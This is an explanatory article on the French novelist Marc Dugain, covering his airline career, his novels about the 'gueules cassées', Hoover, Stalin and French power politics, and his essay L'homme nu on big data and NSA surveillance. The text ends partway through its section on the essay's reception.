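# Marc Dugain: from La Chambre des officiers to writing on digital surveillance

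## Who is Marc Dugain, and how did a financier become a novelist?

Marc Dugain (born 3 May 1957 in Senegal) is a French novelist and film director who first worked in finance and aviation. He made his name with *La Chambre des officiers* (*The Officers' Ward*), a 1998 novel about the *gueules cassées* or "broken faces", the French name for soldiers disfigured in the First World War. He went on to write novels about secret services and political power. Since 2016, when he and the journalist Christophe Labbé published the essay *L'homme nu*, he has also written about big data, the collection and analysis of very large stores of data, and about transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The publisher Albin Michel, in its note on his novel *Submersion* (2026), ranks him among the most popular novelists in France. Publishers have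 an interest in promoting their authors, but the sales of his first book partly support the claim.

### Finance and airlines

Dugain moved to Grenoble at the age of six and went to school there. He took a degree at the city's Institut d'études politiques, then qualified in chartered accountancy. According to Normandie pour la Paix, a peace forum, he went on to monitor financial activity at the French Ministry of Finance. He left to found a financial engineering company that specialised in funding means of transport in France and the United States. He also taught finance at Emlyon, a business school in Lyon.

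Regional airlines seldom pay cash for their aircraft, so the step from arranging finance to running an airline is probably shorter than it looks. By 2000 Dugain was managing Proteus Airlines and Flandre Air, "among other airlines", according to Normandie pour la Paix. Proteus, founded in 1986 and based in Saint-Étienne, flew mostly small turboprops under a franchise agreement with Air France. It carried 198,000 passengers in 1999 and had quadrupled its turnover in four years. In 2000, as Flight International reported, it completed its purchase of Flandre Air, a family firm from Lille, becoming one of the largest independent airlines in France.

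The two companies were large only in relative terms. Flight International's figures for their fleets add up to 34 aeroplanes, while Aviation Strategy counted 43 in February 2000. They also had 28 regional jets on order from the Brazilian maker Embraer, a heavy commitment for businesses of that size.

Their independence did not last. Air France had a financial interest in Proteus when Doyle and Legros wrote about the French regional carriers in early 2000, and by that October Moxon was describing Proteus and Flandre Air as Air France subsidiaries. Agence Europe reported that Air France planned to merge them with a third carrier, Regional Airlines, in the summer of 2001, but Jacques Bankir, who ran the merged company, Régional, later wrote that all three had ceased operations in March of that year. He told Aviation International News that Régional was a new airline, with 75 aircraft and 1,500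 employees, and that he was restructuring it completely. Bankir also wrote that the company went from heavy losses to near profitability, though he had reason to make the starting point look bad and did not say which of the three airlines had been losing money.

Dugain therefore left Proteus and Flandre Air by the spring of 2001, and may have left in 2000, when Air France took control. He was already a published novelist by then. *La Chambre des officiers* had been out for about two years when he was running the airlines, and his second novel, *Campagne anglaise*, came out in 2000.

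The hero of Dugain's novel *L'Avion, Poutine, l'Amérique... et moi* (2024) works in New York finance in the 1980s, returns to Europe as the Soviet empire collapses, and has become a writer by the age of about forty. He clearly resembles Dugain, but the book is fiction and so is not evidence of what Dugain did in those years.

### The grandfather's story

Dugain began the book that changed his career as something for his family. His maternal grandfather, Eugène Fournier, was an engineer who lost his nose and part of his face in the First World War. Fournier spent several years in the Val-de-Grâce military hospital in Paris, then went back to engineering and married a woman fourteen years younger. He spent the end of his life in a château belonging to the Union des blessés de la face et de la tête, the association of men with face and head wounds. These details come from Croix de guerre et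 valeur militaire's *Dans les livres* (2023), an article on the comic-strip version of the novel.

As a child in the 1960s, Dugain spent his holidays with these grandparents and regularly went with his grandfather to Moussy-le-Vieux, the veterans' home north-east of Paris. *La Chambre des officiers and Recapturing the Evanescent Memory of the Great War* (Emplaincourt, 2018) gives the fullest account of what came of those visits. For decades Dugain remembered his grandfather only as a man with half a face, until he came across a photograph from the eve of the war that showed a very handsome young man. His grandmother, before she died, pressed him to write her husband's story. Dugain has been rather matter-of-fact about this part of his childhood, telling Peter Lennon of the *Guardian*, whom Emplaincourt quotes, that he "did not think it exceptional".

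(Normandie pour la Paix has the grandfather working at Moussy-le-Vieux. The other accounts make him a visitor and then a resident, which fits better with a man who had gone back to engineering.)

According to the same outline, Dugain started writing at thirty-five, which means 1992 or early 1993, but the novel appeared when he was about forty-one. Emplaincourt, drawing on a French television programme, explains the gap. Dugain first wrote the text strictly as a family memoir, titled *Le Canard et le masticateur* (The Duck and the Masticator), and was invited to submit it for publication only five years later. The editor insisted on a new title for marketing purposes.

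*La chambre des officiers* was published in 1998, though accounts also differ on the year. Normandie pour la Paix gives 1998 in its text and 1999 in its list of works, and Albin Michel gives both dates in a single author's note. The French defence ministry's library catalogue lists the novel's legal deposit, the copies a French publisher must lodge with the state, under 1998. A separate entry covers the 1999 printing, which is probably the source of the later date.

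How closely the novel follows the real man is harder to settle, but Emplaincourt's term "quasi-biographical" seems about right. Europa Editions' *Marc Dugain*, a short note from one of his English-language publishers, presents the book simply as an account of his grandfather's war. Dugain gave his hero his grandfather's surname and profession, but the hero never reaches the trenches, whereas Croix de guerre et valeur militaire says that the grandfather, Eugène Fournier, was wounded in one. Emplaincourt says he was wounded on the banks of the Meuse in August 1914, exactly as the hero is, but the novel may have influenced this account.

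### The ward

Adrien Fournier, a lieutenant of engineers, leaves his village in the Dordogne on 2 August 1914. In Paris he spends one night with a woman called Clémence. Days later he rides out with two companions to find a site for a bridge over the Meuse, and a stray shell kills them and destroys the middle of his face. He has not yet seen the enemy, and La Chambre des officiers opens with his words "La guerre de 14, je ne l'ai pas connue" ("I never knew the war of 1914"). He spends the next five years in a ward of the Val-de-Grâce and undergoes sixteen operations.

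Fournier makes three lifelong friends among the other patients. Henri de Penanster is a devout Breton aristocrat, Pierre Weil is a Jewish pilot who was burned when his plane came down, and Marguerite is a nurse who was disfigured and deafened by a German shell at a field hospital. After the armistice, Fournier and Weil meet every weekend in Montmartre, and during the next war Penanster hides them both from the Germans for two years in an underground shelter. A new generation of disfigured men attends Penanster's funeral in 1946. Fournier wonders what will become of them, and Weil answers that the older men will teach them gaiety.

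Dugain's subject was unusual. Melić, a literary scholar who has written about the novel in Serbian, notes that about 15 per cent of wounded French soldiers had facial wounds and that nearly 15,000 of them counted as *gueules cassées*, yet few war narratives deal with them. His choice of narrator was also unusual. A small wave of French fiction about such men appeared in the 1930s, but according to the historian Marjorie Gehrhardt, cited in Chevalier's *Les gueules cassées ou l'éthique de l'écran crevé* (2018), the disfigured man never tells his own story in these works. The narrator is always someone whose face is intact. In Dugain's novel, Fournier tells his own story, and from the moment he wakes in the ward the reader knows only what he can see or hear from his bed.

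He sees medicine practised by trial and error. An orderly takes the mirrors off the walls before the ward fills up, so a patient must judge his face by how other people look at it. Plaster casts of ruined faces hang in the operating theatre. A separate room holds contraptions for forcing jaws back into use, which the patients name after the victims of torture. An officer called Levauchelle arrives in November 1915 with a hole in the middle of his face, "as if the flesh had been sucked in from the inside" (Dugain, *The Officers' Ward*, English translation, 2000). Surgeons elsewhere have already tried three grafts on him, with cartilage from a pig, a sow and a calf, and his body has rejected them all.

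Dugain does not portray the doctors as villains. Fournier comes to respect his surgeon, and the operations slowly give him back a palate and a jaw. The horror comes more from how much treatment such an injury requires. On the day before each operation, Fournier thinks of Sisyphus and decides that the punishment "must now equal what has become our means of destruction". Industry has created new ways to destroy a face, and surgeons have to learn how to rebuild one by operating on living men. Fournier's thought about Sisyphus is the closest the novel comes to a general statement about technology.

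The state is less prominent and appears mainly through military rank. Dugain's hospital puts infantrymen and officers on separate floors, and Fournier's ward is spacious and calm while the men below lie in crowded rooms. The state also appears in Weil's one outburst of anger, when he describes the antisemitism he met in the air force and says that a Jew in French aviation is a crow in an eagle's nest. There is little outright accusation. When Fournier and Clémence argue about who is to blame for the war, she blames religion and he blames the Germans, and neither mentions the French government. The friends in the ward agree early on to give up bitterness. Readers who know Dugain's later books may expect an indictment of those in power, but they will have to supply much of it from their own knowledge of history.

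Georges Clemenceau, the prime minister, had five *gueules cassées* brought to the signing of the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919 and seated where every delegate had to pass them. The historian Sophie Delaporte thinks they were there to shame the Germans, and Emplaincourt agrees. According to Croix de guerre et valeur militaire, disabled veterans saw no real improvement until 1924, when public bodies reserved posts for them and companies with more than ten employees were given a hiring quota, at reduced pay. The *gueules cassées*' own association got no public money for a home and could not open one until 1927, with funds from a subscription and a raffle. Chevalier describes how its members learned to use their faces in these appeals, for instance on lottery posters, to remind the French of what they owed. The château that Dugain visited as a boy was part of this self-help effort.

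### Prizes and the film

The book won many prizes, including the Prix des Libraires, the Prix des Deux Magots and the Prix Roger-Nimier. Normandie pour la Paix counts twenty, while other sources count eighteen. By 2023 the novel had sold more than a million copies. It has also been used in schools. A 2013 worksheet from the Académie de Lyon, the regional school authority, pairs an extract with a painting of war cripples by the German artist Otto Dix.

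François Dupeyron directed the film, which premiered at the Cannes festival in May 2001, only weeks after Air France had dissolved Dugain's old airlines in a merger. Dupeyron stayed close to the book. According to Emplaincourt, its 171 pages supplied almost all of the characters' lines and much of the décor. The film was nominated for nine Césars, the French film awards, and won two, for Tetsuo Nagata's photography and for André Dussollier as best supporting actor.

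The novel was difficult to adapt mainly because a cinema audience has to look at Fournier, whereas a reader can follow his thoughts for a hundred pages without seeing him. Dupeyron therefore delays showing his face. He films Fournier from behind or in profile, or shoots from the bed at the tilted angle of a man lying down, and has a doctor describe the wound aloud. Fournier catches sight of himself in a window pane only after some forty-eight minutes. Chevalier interprets this as training the audience to look at the face at the same pace as Fournier. She also points out a drawback, which is that the face on screen is always softened in some way, by make-up, shadow, a dressing or a blurred reflection. Dugain could describe it more bluntly in prose.

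The film and the novel end differently. Dupeyron leaves out the novel's decades after the war and ends the film in 1919. Fournier wins over a frightened child on the metro by pulling faces, and in the street he happens to meet a woman with whom he may begin a relationship. According to Emplaincourt, Dupeyron considered a last scene with Fournier married and holding a baby, but dropped it because it was too sad and he feared it would weaken the film. Dugain kept the marriage and children in his novel because his grandfather had married and had children.

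## What do his novels and films of 2000 to 2018 say about power?

The patients in *La Chambre des officiers* seldom ask who sent them to war, and Dugain turned to that sort of question only seven years later. His second novel, *Campagne anglaise* (2000), deals with class and nationality in private life. His third, *Heureux comme Dieu en France* (2002), follows a young man in the French Resistance and won the Prix Bretagne. In 2005 he published a novel about the head of the FBI, and for the next twelve years he wrote mostly about powerful people and the secret services that help or threaten them.

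Dugain also wrote about other subjects in these years. *En bas, les nuages* (2008) is a collection of stories. *L'Insomnie des étoiles* (2010), set in defeated Germany in 1945, won the prize for a historical novel at the Blois history festival. *Avenue des géants* (2012) is about a murderer, and *Intérieur jour* (2018) came out just before he turned to the future in *Transparence*.

### Hoover's files

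J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 to 1972. *La Malédiction d'Edgar* (2005) purports to be the memoirs of Clyde Tolson, Hoover's deputy and, in the novel, his lover. Tolson mixes his recollections with notes from Hoover's files and reconstructed conversations. In a prologue, a man who wants to make a film buys the manuscript without reading it. He does not mind if it is forged, because he would find the wish to forge it just as interesting.

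Hoover's power comes from his files. His job gives him a reason to watch almost anyone, and he keeps what his agents learn about a politician's money or sex life whether or not it relates to a crime. He doesn't have to publish any of it. A president who suspects that a file exists has good reason to keep Hoover in office, and each further year there lets Hoover add to it.

Morello (2012), in *Marc Dugain, écriture de l'histoire et portraits de monstres*, gives an example from the notes on Kennedy. They describe a coarse flatterer who began by rigging markets and cheating small shareholders, and who pursues women as far as the lavatory. (Morello puts this among the portraits of presidents, but the early career sounds much more like that of Joseph Kennedy, the president's father.)

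The power that a secret of this kind gives depends on how much scandal it would cause. The film-maker in the prologue wants to explore the paranoia and racism that flourished under what he calls America's founding prudishness, and Hoover benefits from that prudishness. The publisher's blurb on Open Library's page for *La malédiction d'Edgar* calls Hoover a man who set himself up as the guarantor of morality. Hoover faces the same threat as his victims because he has to hide his life with Tolson.

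Hoover can also decide which crimes the country worries about. Reasoning that Napoleon and Hitler were both defeated because they fought on two fronts, he denies that the Mafia exists and spends his resources on the American left. Tolson is relaxed about what the public knows. He compares democracy to a family with very young children, who ask where babies come from, are told that they grow in cabbages, and work out the truth later.

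The novel won the Prix Simenon, and *L'Express* reviewed it under the title "Machiavel au FBI". When the Dutch translation appeared, *Vrij Nederland* (2007) pointed out a list of sources at the back and a statement that the story is based on true events. Dugain treats the truth of the memoirs as unimportant in his prologue, yet he uses the list of sources to encourage readers to trust them.

Historians would accept some of it. According to Business Standard's review, *G-Man*, Beverly Gage of Yale agrees in her biography *G-Man* (2022) that Hoover was a redbaiter and a wiretapper, but objects to casting him as a "rogue actor". Kirkus Reviews' *G-Man* adds that she disagrees with the many writers who believe he gained his power by blackmailing presidents and attorneys general. Hoover served under eight presidents, and some of them surely kept him because they liked what he did for them. Blackmail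 explains why people feared him better than it explains how he kept the same job for 48 years, and a novel built around the files makes the politicians look more like victims than they were.

### From Stalin to the *Kursk*

The Russian nuclear submarine *Kursk* sank in the Barents Sea in August 2000. Nobody attempted an effective rescue in time and the whole crew died, according to the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense's record for Dugain's next novel, *Une exécution ordinaire* (2007). The novel's narrator, Pavel, has lost his son in the disaster, though Dugain renames the submarine the *Oskar*. To explain the death, Pavel goes back half a century, to his mother and Stalin.

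His mother, Olga, is a urologist in a suburban Moscow hospital who can relieve pain with her hands. A colleague records this gift, and agents take her to Stalin, who is ill and has just got rid of his own doctor. Nobody may know that she treats him. She tells her husband, Vassili, that she has a lover and leaves him, hoping to save his life, but the police torture him anyway.

Stalin likes to explain himself to her. He says terror means that everyone in the Soviet Union, including his friends, knows they may be ordered executed at any moment for no real reason. It needs "a subtle dosage", because otherwise he would have to kill far too many people. It must seem irrational to its victims, though those who inflict it treat it almost as a science. Stalin and Hoover both rely on people's fear of what may happen to them, but Hoover's victims know what they have done.

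The second part moves to the KGB, the Soviet secret service, where a general and a colonel discuss a recruit called Vladimir Plotov, a thinly disguised Vladimir Putin. They also calmly discuss the end of communism. They can accept losing the doctrine, but they reject a new Nuremberg, a public trial of the old regime. Dugain links Soviet and post-Soviet Russia through the secret service, which survives the fall of the state with its people and habits intact. The businessmen who grow rich in the 1990s are naive to think that a service built over seventy years will let them keep the money. Plotov promises to take the economy back for the people, but a new set of predators replaces the old one.

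Dugain arranges the book to bring out the likeness. The first chapter centres on Stalin and the second-to-last on Plotov, and Pavel is born around the time of Stalin's death, which makes him, as Morello puts it, a little like a son of Stalin. But the two rulers handle speech differently. Stalin uses silence as a weapon, while Plotov, who learned at the KGB that talking is the beginning of betrayal, chats about himself constantly in office and gives nothing away. This seems to be the sharpest observation in the comparison, because it allows for a ruler who controls information without terrorising everyone. It also weakens the claim of continuity, since a country whose president has to charm the public has changed a good deal since 1953.

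The novel won the Grand Prix RTL-Lire. Morello reads it and the Hoover book as a pair, one for each Cold War empire, and finds the same misogyny, antisemitism and anxiety in Stalin and Hoover. He specifies that he means the Hoover of Dugain's novel. Dugain largely created the resemblance, since he wrote both men's private conversations. Morello concedes that Hoover was no Stalin and that Dugain does not offer a key to understanding the twentieth century.

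### The *L'Emprise* trilogy

*Emprise* means a hold, and in *L'Emprise* (2014) nearly every character has a hold on somebody else. Philippe Launay is the favourite to become president of France, and his most dangerous opponent, Lubiack, belongs to his own party. The CIA and the head of Arlena, a large military and industrial group, support Launay. Ange Corti runs the DCRI, then the French domestic intelligence service. According to the publisher's summary in Perlego's *Trilogie de l'emprise (Tome 1)*, a secret agent called Lorraine has to find out what connects such people with a fashionable Chinese photographer and a trade unionist who has vanished after the murder of his family.

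Zohin (2025), in *Le droit et la politique dans L'Emprise de Marc Dugain*, traces how pressure passes from one character to the next, starting with an affair over sixteen waste incinerators. A journalist discovers that one of them stands next to a sports ground, and that four former players have leukaemia ten years after its installation. Bribed experts had supplied false reports, and politicians had taken money over the contract. Lubiack uses the affair to try to bring Launay down. With help from the intelligence services, Launay then finds out that Lubiack has accounts in tax havens and a shell company in the Maghreb. Each man can now ruin the other, but neither case reaches a court.

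Arlena's backing binds both sides, because politicians need industry's support and industry needs contracts from them. American and Chinese interests also influence government appointments. The intelligence services know all of this. Corti has compromising information on everybody, while Launay's people search his past and find nothing to use against him, so he is the most feared man in the book. His agents are less secure. Lorraine's service takes the murder file from her without explanation, then threatens to kill her because she knows too much.

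In *Quinquennat* (2015), named after the French president's five-year term, Launay wants a place in history and puts a new constitution to a referendum. He also tries to escape the American services' hold on him. The publisher's summary on Margins describes a fight to the death with his rival, in which destroying the other man becomes an end in itself. *Ultime partie* (2016) completes the story.

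The two earlier novels each have a single main narrator, Tolson in one and Pavel in the other. Here Dugain writes in the third person and moves between the camps. This suits the plot, in which nobody sits in the middle collecting information as Hoover did. The president is as compromised as anyone, and even the spies spy on one another.

As Zohin remarks, academic critics have paid the book little attention. She points out that it contains no judges, lawyers or trials, and she considers Dugain's pessimism excessive, citing the recent trial and imprisonment of a former French president as evidence that the courts still work. Her objection is fair, but the former president went to prison more than a decade after leaving office, and Dugain's subject is what politicians can get away with while they are in power or close to it.

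Zohin also believes that Dugain is denouncing mass surveillance, but her examples do not really support this. Somebody bugs the bedroom of Launay's wife, somebody bugs Lorraine's flat, and Lorraine follows the photographer and documents her finances and friends. In each case a service has picked out a person and wants something from her. Mass surveillance instead means collecting data on everyone, with no particular target, and Dugain took that up in *L'homme nu*, which came out in the same year as *Ultime partie*.

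He wrote about America again in *Ils vont tuer Robert Kennedy* (2017), which won the Prix Joseph Kessel. Its narrator, a history professor in British Columbia, is convinced that his parents' deaths in the late 1960s are connected to Robert Kennedy's assassination. Once again hidden interests decide public events, but this time the theory comes from a man with a personal need to believe it, and a reader may wonder how far to trust him.

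### The films

After another director filmed his first novel, Dugain chose to adapt *Une exécution ordinaire* himself. The film opened in France on 3 February 2010. André Dussollier, who also appeared in *La Chambre des officiers*, plays Stalin, and Marina Hands plays the doctor. The film cost $9.2 million and took in $1.3 million. The European Audiovisual Observatory counts 251,778 admissions across Europe, nearly all of them in France.

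British critics liked it better than those figures suggest. In *An Ordinary Execution (12a)*, Quinn (2010) made it his film of the week in the *Independent* and called Dussollier's impersonation extraordinary. Peter Bradshaw of the *Guardian* gave it four stars out of five, according to Across the Arts' *An Ordinary Execution*. But in Rotten Tomatoes' *An Ordinary Execution*, Trevor Johnston of *Time Out* found it "slightly academic" and Alistair Harkness of the *Scotsman* thought it flat and better suited to the theatre.

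Films de France's *Une exécution ordinaire (2010)* observes that Dugain filmed only the part about Stalin and the doctor. The result is a tight drama for two actors, but it loses the book's argument. Without the KGB officers, Plotov and the submarine, the film is about a dead tyrant and doesn't address modern Russia.

Dugain also adapted Chekhov's *A Boring Story* for the theatre. When the owner of the Théâtre de l'Atelier in Paris suggested that he direct it too, he thought of John Kennedy, who was asked why he had made his brother attorney general and said it was so his brother could learn some law.

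His next two films were for television. He and Yves Angelo directed *La bonté des femmes* (2011), for which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *La bonté des femmes* records no cinema admissions. *La Malédiction d'Edgar* (2013), a docudrama with Brian Cox as Hoover, combines acted scenes with archive footage. The novel spans half a century, but according to TMDB's *The Curse of Edgar (2013)*, the film focuses on Hoover's struggle with the Kennedys between 1960 and 1963.

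Normandie pour la Paix wrongly credits this film with the award for best director at the Berlin film festival. Rot or Not's *The Curse of Edgar* dates the film to October 2013, so the most likely festival is that of February 2014, but Berlinale's *Awards* shows that Richard Linklater won the prize that year for *Boyhood*. David Gordon Green won it in 2013, as Screen Daily reported.

The same biography says that *L'Échange des princesses* (2017) received a César nomination for best film, but Académie des César's *Catalogue officiel César 2018* (2018) lists it as a nominee for best foreign film, alongside *Dunkirk* and *La La Land*. Although it is in French and has a French director, it presumably counted as foreign because its main producer was not French. Dugain adapted the film from a novel by Chantal Thomas about the exchange of royal children between France and Spain in the 1720s, when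 an eleven-year-old Louis XV was to marry a Spanish infanta of about four. He then filmed Balzac's *Eugénie Grandet* (2021), in which a rich miser rules his wife and daughter.

Through his company High Sea Production, Dugain has also produced or co-produced other directors' work, including *Mustang*, *Papicha* and *M*, and several television series. He wrote a Korean spy series, *Klaus 47*, for the producer Kim Jee-woon.

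### One history of power?

In an October 2025 essay, Rentrée littéraire's *Chronicle of power from Versailles to Silicon Valley*, the literary scholar Kai Nonnenmacher treats Dugain's books as a connected whole with five stages. The first is physical destruction, in *La Chambre des officiers*. The next three are institutional control, in the novels on Hoover and Stalin; the manipulation of a whole political system, in *L'Emprise*; and digital subjugation, in *L'homme nu* and *Transparence*. The last is the justification of violence, in *Légitime violence* (2025), where Dugain returns to the court of Louis XIV. Nonnenmacher's main argument is that power grows less visible as it moves from the trenches to digital control, and that people increasingly consent to it.

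Nonnenmacher's scheme works well for Hoover, whom he regards as a forerunner of digital surveillance. It works less well for violence. Stalin's police torture Vassili, someone murders the trade unionist's family in *L'Emprise*, and assassination is the subject of the Robert Kennedy novel. In Dugain's work from 2005 to 2017, powerful people keep killing but get better at concealing who gave the order. This claim is narrower than Nonnenmacher's, and the plots support it.

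The five stages also leave out seven of the twelve books by Dugain that Normandie pour la Paix lists for 2000 to 2018, not counting *L'homme nu* and a contribution to a collective volume. *Avenue des géants* is the hardest of the seven to place. Its hero, Al Kenner, modelled on the serial killer Edmund Kemper, is a very tall and very intelligent young Californian who shoots his grandparents on the day of John Kennedy's assassination. Kenner serves no state or company and has no files on anyone. Nonnenmacher describes the novel as a critique of American capitalism and of manipulation by the media, but he does not include it in his list.

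In 2010 the critic Jean-Paul Enthoven, whom Morello quotes, offered a simpler explanation, that Dugain's real raw material was monsters, physical ones in the first novel and moral ones afterwards. This also describes *Avenue des géants* very well, which appeared two years later. Nonnenmacher rejects this view of Hoover and says that Dugain portrays him as a function, a man whose existence is justified by a system of fear. But Dugain gives Hoover more biography than a function would need, including a dying father, a dead sister and a terror of germs, and has one of his agents joke that he spent half his time at the FBI washing his hands.

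Nonnenmacher's reading fits *L'Emprise* much better. If Launay lost the election, Lubiack would inherit the same backers and blackmail, and Corti would open another file.

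## How did he come to write on big data, and what does he argue?

In *L'homme nu* (2016), Dugain and Christophe Labbé accuse Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon of a secret pact with American intelligence. Dugain had by then been writing about secret services for a decade, but only in novels, while Labbé had covered them as a reporter. With two others, Labbé co-wrote *L'Espion du président* (2012), an investigation of Bernard Squarcini, who had run the DCRI, the service that Ange Corti runs in Dugain's novel *L'Emprise*.

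*La directrice adjointe du «Point» est licenciée pour «motif inavouable»* (Mauduit, 2017) describes Labbé as a well-known investigator at the weekly *Le Point*. Labbé had co-written *Place Beauvau* (2006), named after the address of the French interior ministry. By spring 2016 he was on bad terms with the management of *Le Point*, and the magazine's investigative reporters complained that it was not publishing some of their work. That summer he left for *Le Canard enchaîné*, a satirical weekly known for its scoops.

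It is unclear how Dugain and Labbé divided the writing of *L'homme nu*. Robert Laffont and Plon published it jointly. Laffont had published both of Labbé's earlier books, while Dugain's novels of the time appeared with Gallimard. Labbé had reported on French police and spies for at least ten years, so he probably supplied much of the material on intelligence, but this is a guess based on his career.

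The other influence was Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. In June 2013 newspapers began to publish the secret documents he had given them. Unlike Dugain's Hoover, the NSA could collect data first and decide later whom to watch. Benoît Thieulin, then head of a French government advisory council on digital matters, told the news site Mediapart that even Stalin could not have dreamed of reading the post of 200 million Soviet citizens. He said the NSA could spy on more than a billion people because they left so much data on commercial platforms every day.

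The publisher's summary of *L'homme nu* gives the book a civic motive, ending with "Il est temps d'agir" ("It is time to act"). In his essay for Rentrée littéraire, Nonnenmacher suggests a literary one: the essays with Labbé continue the analysis in the *L'Emprise* trilogy, and the idea of *emprise* returns in them. This is a critic's inference, not Dugain's own account. It explains the book's interest in spies but not its interest in internet companies, because nothing in the trilogy resembles Google. The Snowden disclosures explain the interest in internet companies better, since without them Dugain and Labbé would have had far less evidence linking those companies to the NSA.

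### From free services to "naked men"

The argument starts with products and services that people use willingly. Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon collect billions of pieces of data about people's lives through the internet, smartphones and connected objects. (The authors use "big data" for both the companies and the data they collect.) Many of these services are free because advertisers pay for them. A company that knows more about its users can charge advertisers more to reach them, so it always has a reason to collect more data. Connected objects, such as a watch that counts steps, collect data even when nobody is looking at a screen.

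An intelligence agency can use the same data to find suspects and trace their contacts. It could hardly have persuaded a billion people to carry a tracking device, but it can use data from the devices they have already bought. This argument requires only that the agencies and the companies share an interest, but Dugain and his co-author allege a pact between them. The publisher's summary describes the partnership as a mating that has produced a mutant power that wants to "reformat" humanity.

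Both partners value data about the past mainly as a guide to the future. A shop wants to know what a customer will buy next, and a secret service wants to know who may plant a bomb. Someone who can predict behaviour well enough can often steer it by changing what people see or what is easiest to do, and has less need to give orders. Nonnenmacher calls this a "dictatorship of convenience", in which people submit voluntarily to all-knowing, unaccountable systems. He is writing mainly about Dugain's later novel *Transparence*, but the phrase also fits the essay.

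The philosopher Bernard Harcourt has a different explanation for why people submit. According to Télérama's *Joie d'offrir, plaisir d'être fiché* (2020), he thinks they give themselves away online because they enjoy it, and that exposure on Facebook or Instagram brings them a kind of radiance in return. Convenience and pleasure lead to rather different complaints, because someone who posts holiday photographs wants other people to see them, while someone who looks up a route to the station reveals their location only as a side effect. *L'homme nu* is more convincing about the person looking up a route.

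The authors then claim that the companies regard democracy and its universal values as obsolete, and that a new world oligarchy would benefit. The reasoning is presumably that elections are a slow and crude way of finding out what people want if a company can work it out from their behaviour. This is the weakest step in the argument. A company can make a lot of money from knowing what people want without holding any view about elections, and four large companies are unlikely to share one. In *Les ruses de la raison numérique*, a review published in March 2026, Alexandre mentions that part of the technology sector has since rallied to Donald Trump. That makes the companies' political ambitions more plausible, but it also shows that the sector is divided.

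The last step is the remaking of humanity. Reformatting a disk wipes it and prepares it for new use, and the summary likewise describes the "naked men" of the future as without memory, programmed and under surveillance. The nakedness of the title therefore means losing the past and the independence of mind that people need to object, as well as their privacy. Transhumanism takes the same ambition further, and Dugain made it a subject of *Transparence*.

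### Big Mother

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Big Brother's police watch citizens through a screen that most cannot switch off, and torture those who rebel. Dugain and Labbé call the surveillance power they describe Big Mother and consider it far more terrifying. The name suggests control in the form of care. A mother watches a small child to keep it safe, and the child does not see this as tyranny and has nowhere else to go.

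The comparison with Orwell concerns whether people notice that they are being watched. Orwell's hero can hate Big Brother because he knows he is watched and has seen what happens to others. In Dugain's *Une exécution ordinaire*, Stalin's terror also depends on everybody knowing about it. A person who likes their phone has no such warning and so little reason to resist. This is why the subtitle of *L'homme nu* refers to an *invisible* dictatorship, and why the authors can think it worse than one with prisons.

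The word "dictatorship" is still a stretch. It makes sense only if dictatorship is defined by a lack of accountability rather than by violence. By that definition, Dugain and Labbé have a case. Nobody elected the companies, few users know what the companies have worked out about them, and leaving is difficult when friends and employers all use the same services. But the same could be said of many monopolies, which people don't usually call dictatorships. A dictator can also jail his critics, whereas Dugain and Labbé published their attack with two large Paris houses.

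### The secret pact and PRISM

PRISM, the NSA programme for obtaining users' data from internet companies, is the best test of the alleged pact. Bauman, Bigo and colleagues (2015), in *Repenser l'impact de la surveillance après l'affaire Snowden*, name nine services that supplied the agencies: Microsoft, Google, Yahoo, Facebook, Paltalk, YouTube, Skype, AOL and Apple. Three of the four companies accused in *L'homme nu* are there, but Amazon is not. (Amazon did have a contract to provide cloud computing to the CIA, which the press reported in 2013.)

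The companies supplied the data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a provision Congress added in 2008. It allows the American government to target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the general rules, usually once a year. The government then sends a company an identifier, such as an email address, and the company must hand over the communications linked to it. The company can challenge the order in court but cannot tell the user about it.

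When the story broke in June 2013, the companies denied giving the NSA direct access to their servers, and Apple said it had never heard of PRISM. Both statements could be true of a company that handed over data whenever it received an order, without knowing the NSA's name for the programme. But there is good evidence that at least one company, Yahoo, was unwilling. It fought an order under an earlier version of the law and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day.

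The agencies also took data without asking. According to Bauman and colleagues, the British programme Tempora used some 200 interceptors on cables linking the British Isles to western Europe and the United States. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying traffic between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's, and Google hurried to encrypt those links. The agencies would have had less need to tap the companies' cables if they had a secret pact with them.

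Bauman and colleagues describe the companies' cooperation as "voluntary or forced". The evidence points more to compulsion than to a pact. The companies gathered the data for their own profit, and the state used the law to take what it wanted. The cooperation was secret until 2013, but Congress has had to renew Section 702 several times since passing it, and has debated it in public each time. In April 2024 Congress extended it for only two years, to April 2026, while widening the range of businesses that the government can compel to help. Under that extension, foreigners, including the French readers of *L'homme nu*, still had no right to an individual warrant.

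Two other writers suggest how *L'homme nu* could have made a stronger case without a secret agreement. Félix Tréguer argues in *L'utopie déchue* that states have brought every new means of communication since the printing press under control, and that they regained their hold on the internet through alliances with "the lords of digital capitalism". Sébastien Broca, whose book *Pris dans la toile* (2025) Alexandre reviews, points out that in return the French and American states enthusiastically let the companies grow into monopolies. Such an alliance can develop gradually through laws and contracts, without a single founding agreement. It also gives the state a larger role than it has in *L'homme nu*, where power is passing to something new.

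The book's central charge, at least as the summary puts it, leaves out the French state. Bauman and colleagues report that France's foreign intelligence service apparently tapped undersea cables from its base in Djibouti, and that German and Swedish services had similar operations. They also describe agencies getting round their own laws by having a foreign partner watch their citizens. Labbé, who had written a book about a French spy chief, knew that surveillance was not limited to the United States.

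The summary of the first edition of Dugain and Labbé's *L'homme nu* refers to a secret pact without qualification. For the paperback (2017), the publisher put "pacte secret" in quotation marks and dropped the mention of a world oligarchy. The publisher may have had some doubts about the wording, but it could equally have added the quotation marks for emphasis and cut the oligarchy for lack of space.

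### Objections and reception

Bauman and colleagues anticipated the approach of *L'homme nu* in an article whose French version came out the year before the book. They feared that the debate after Snowden would get stuck on well-worn ideas, such as Orwell's predictions coming true or democracies turning totalitarian in the name of protection. They considered fears of a Big Brother largely unfounded, because intelligence agencies understand much less than they collect.

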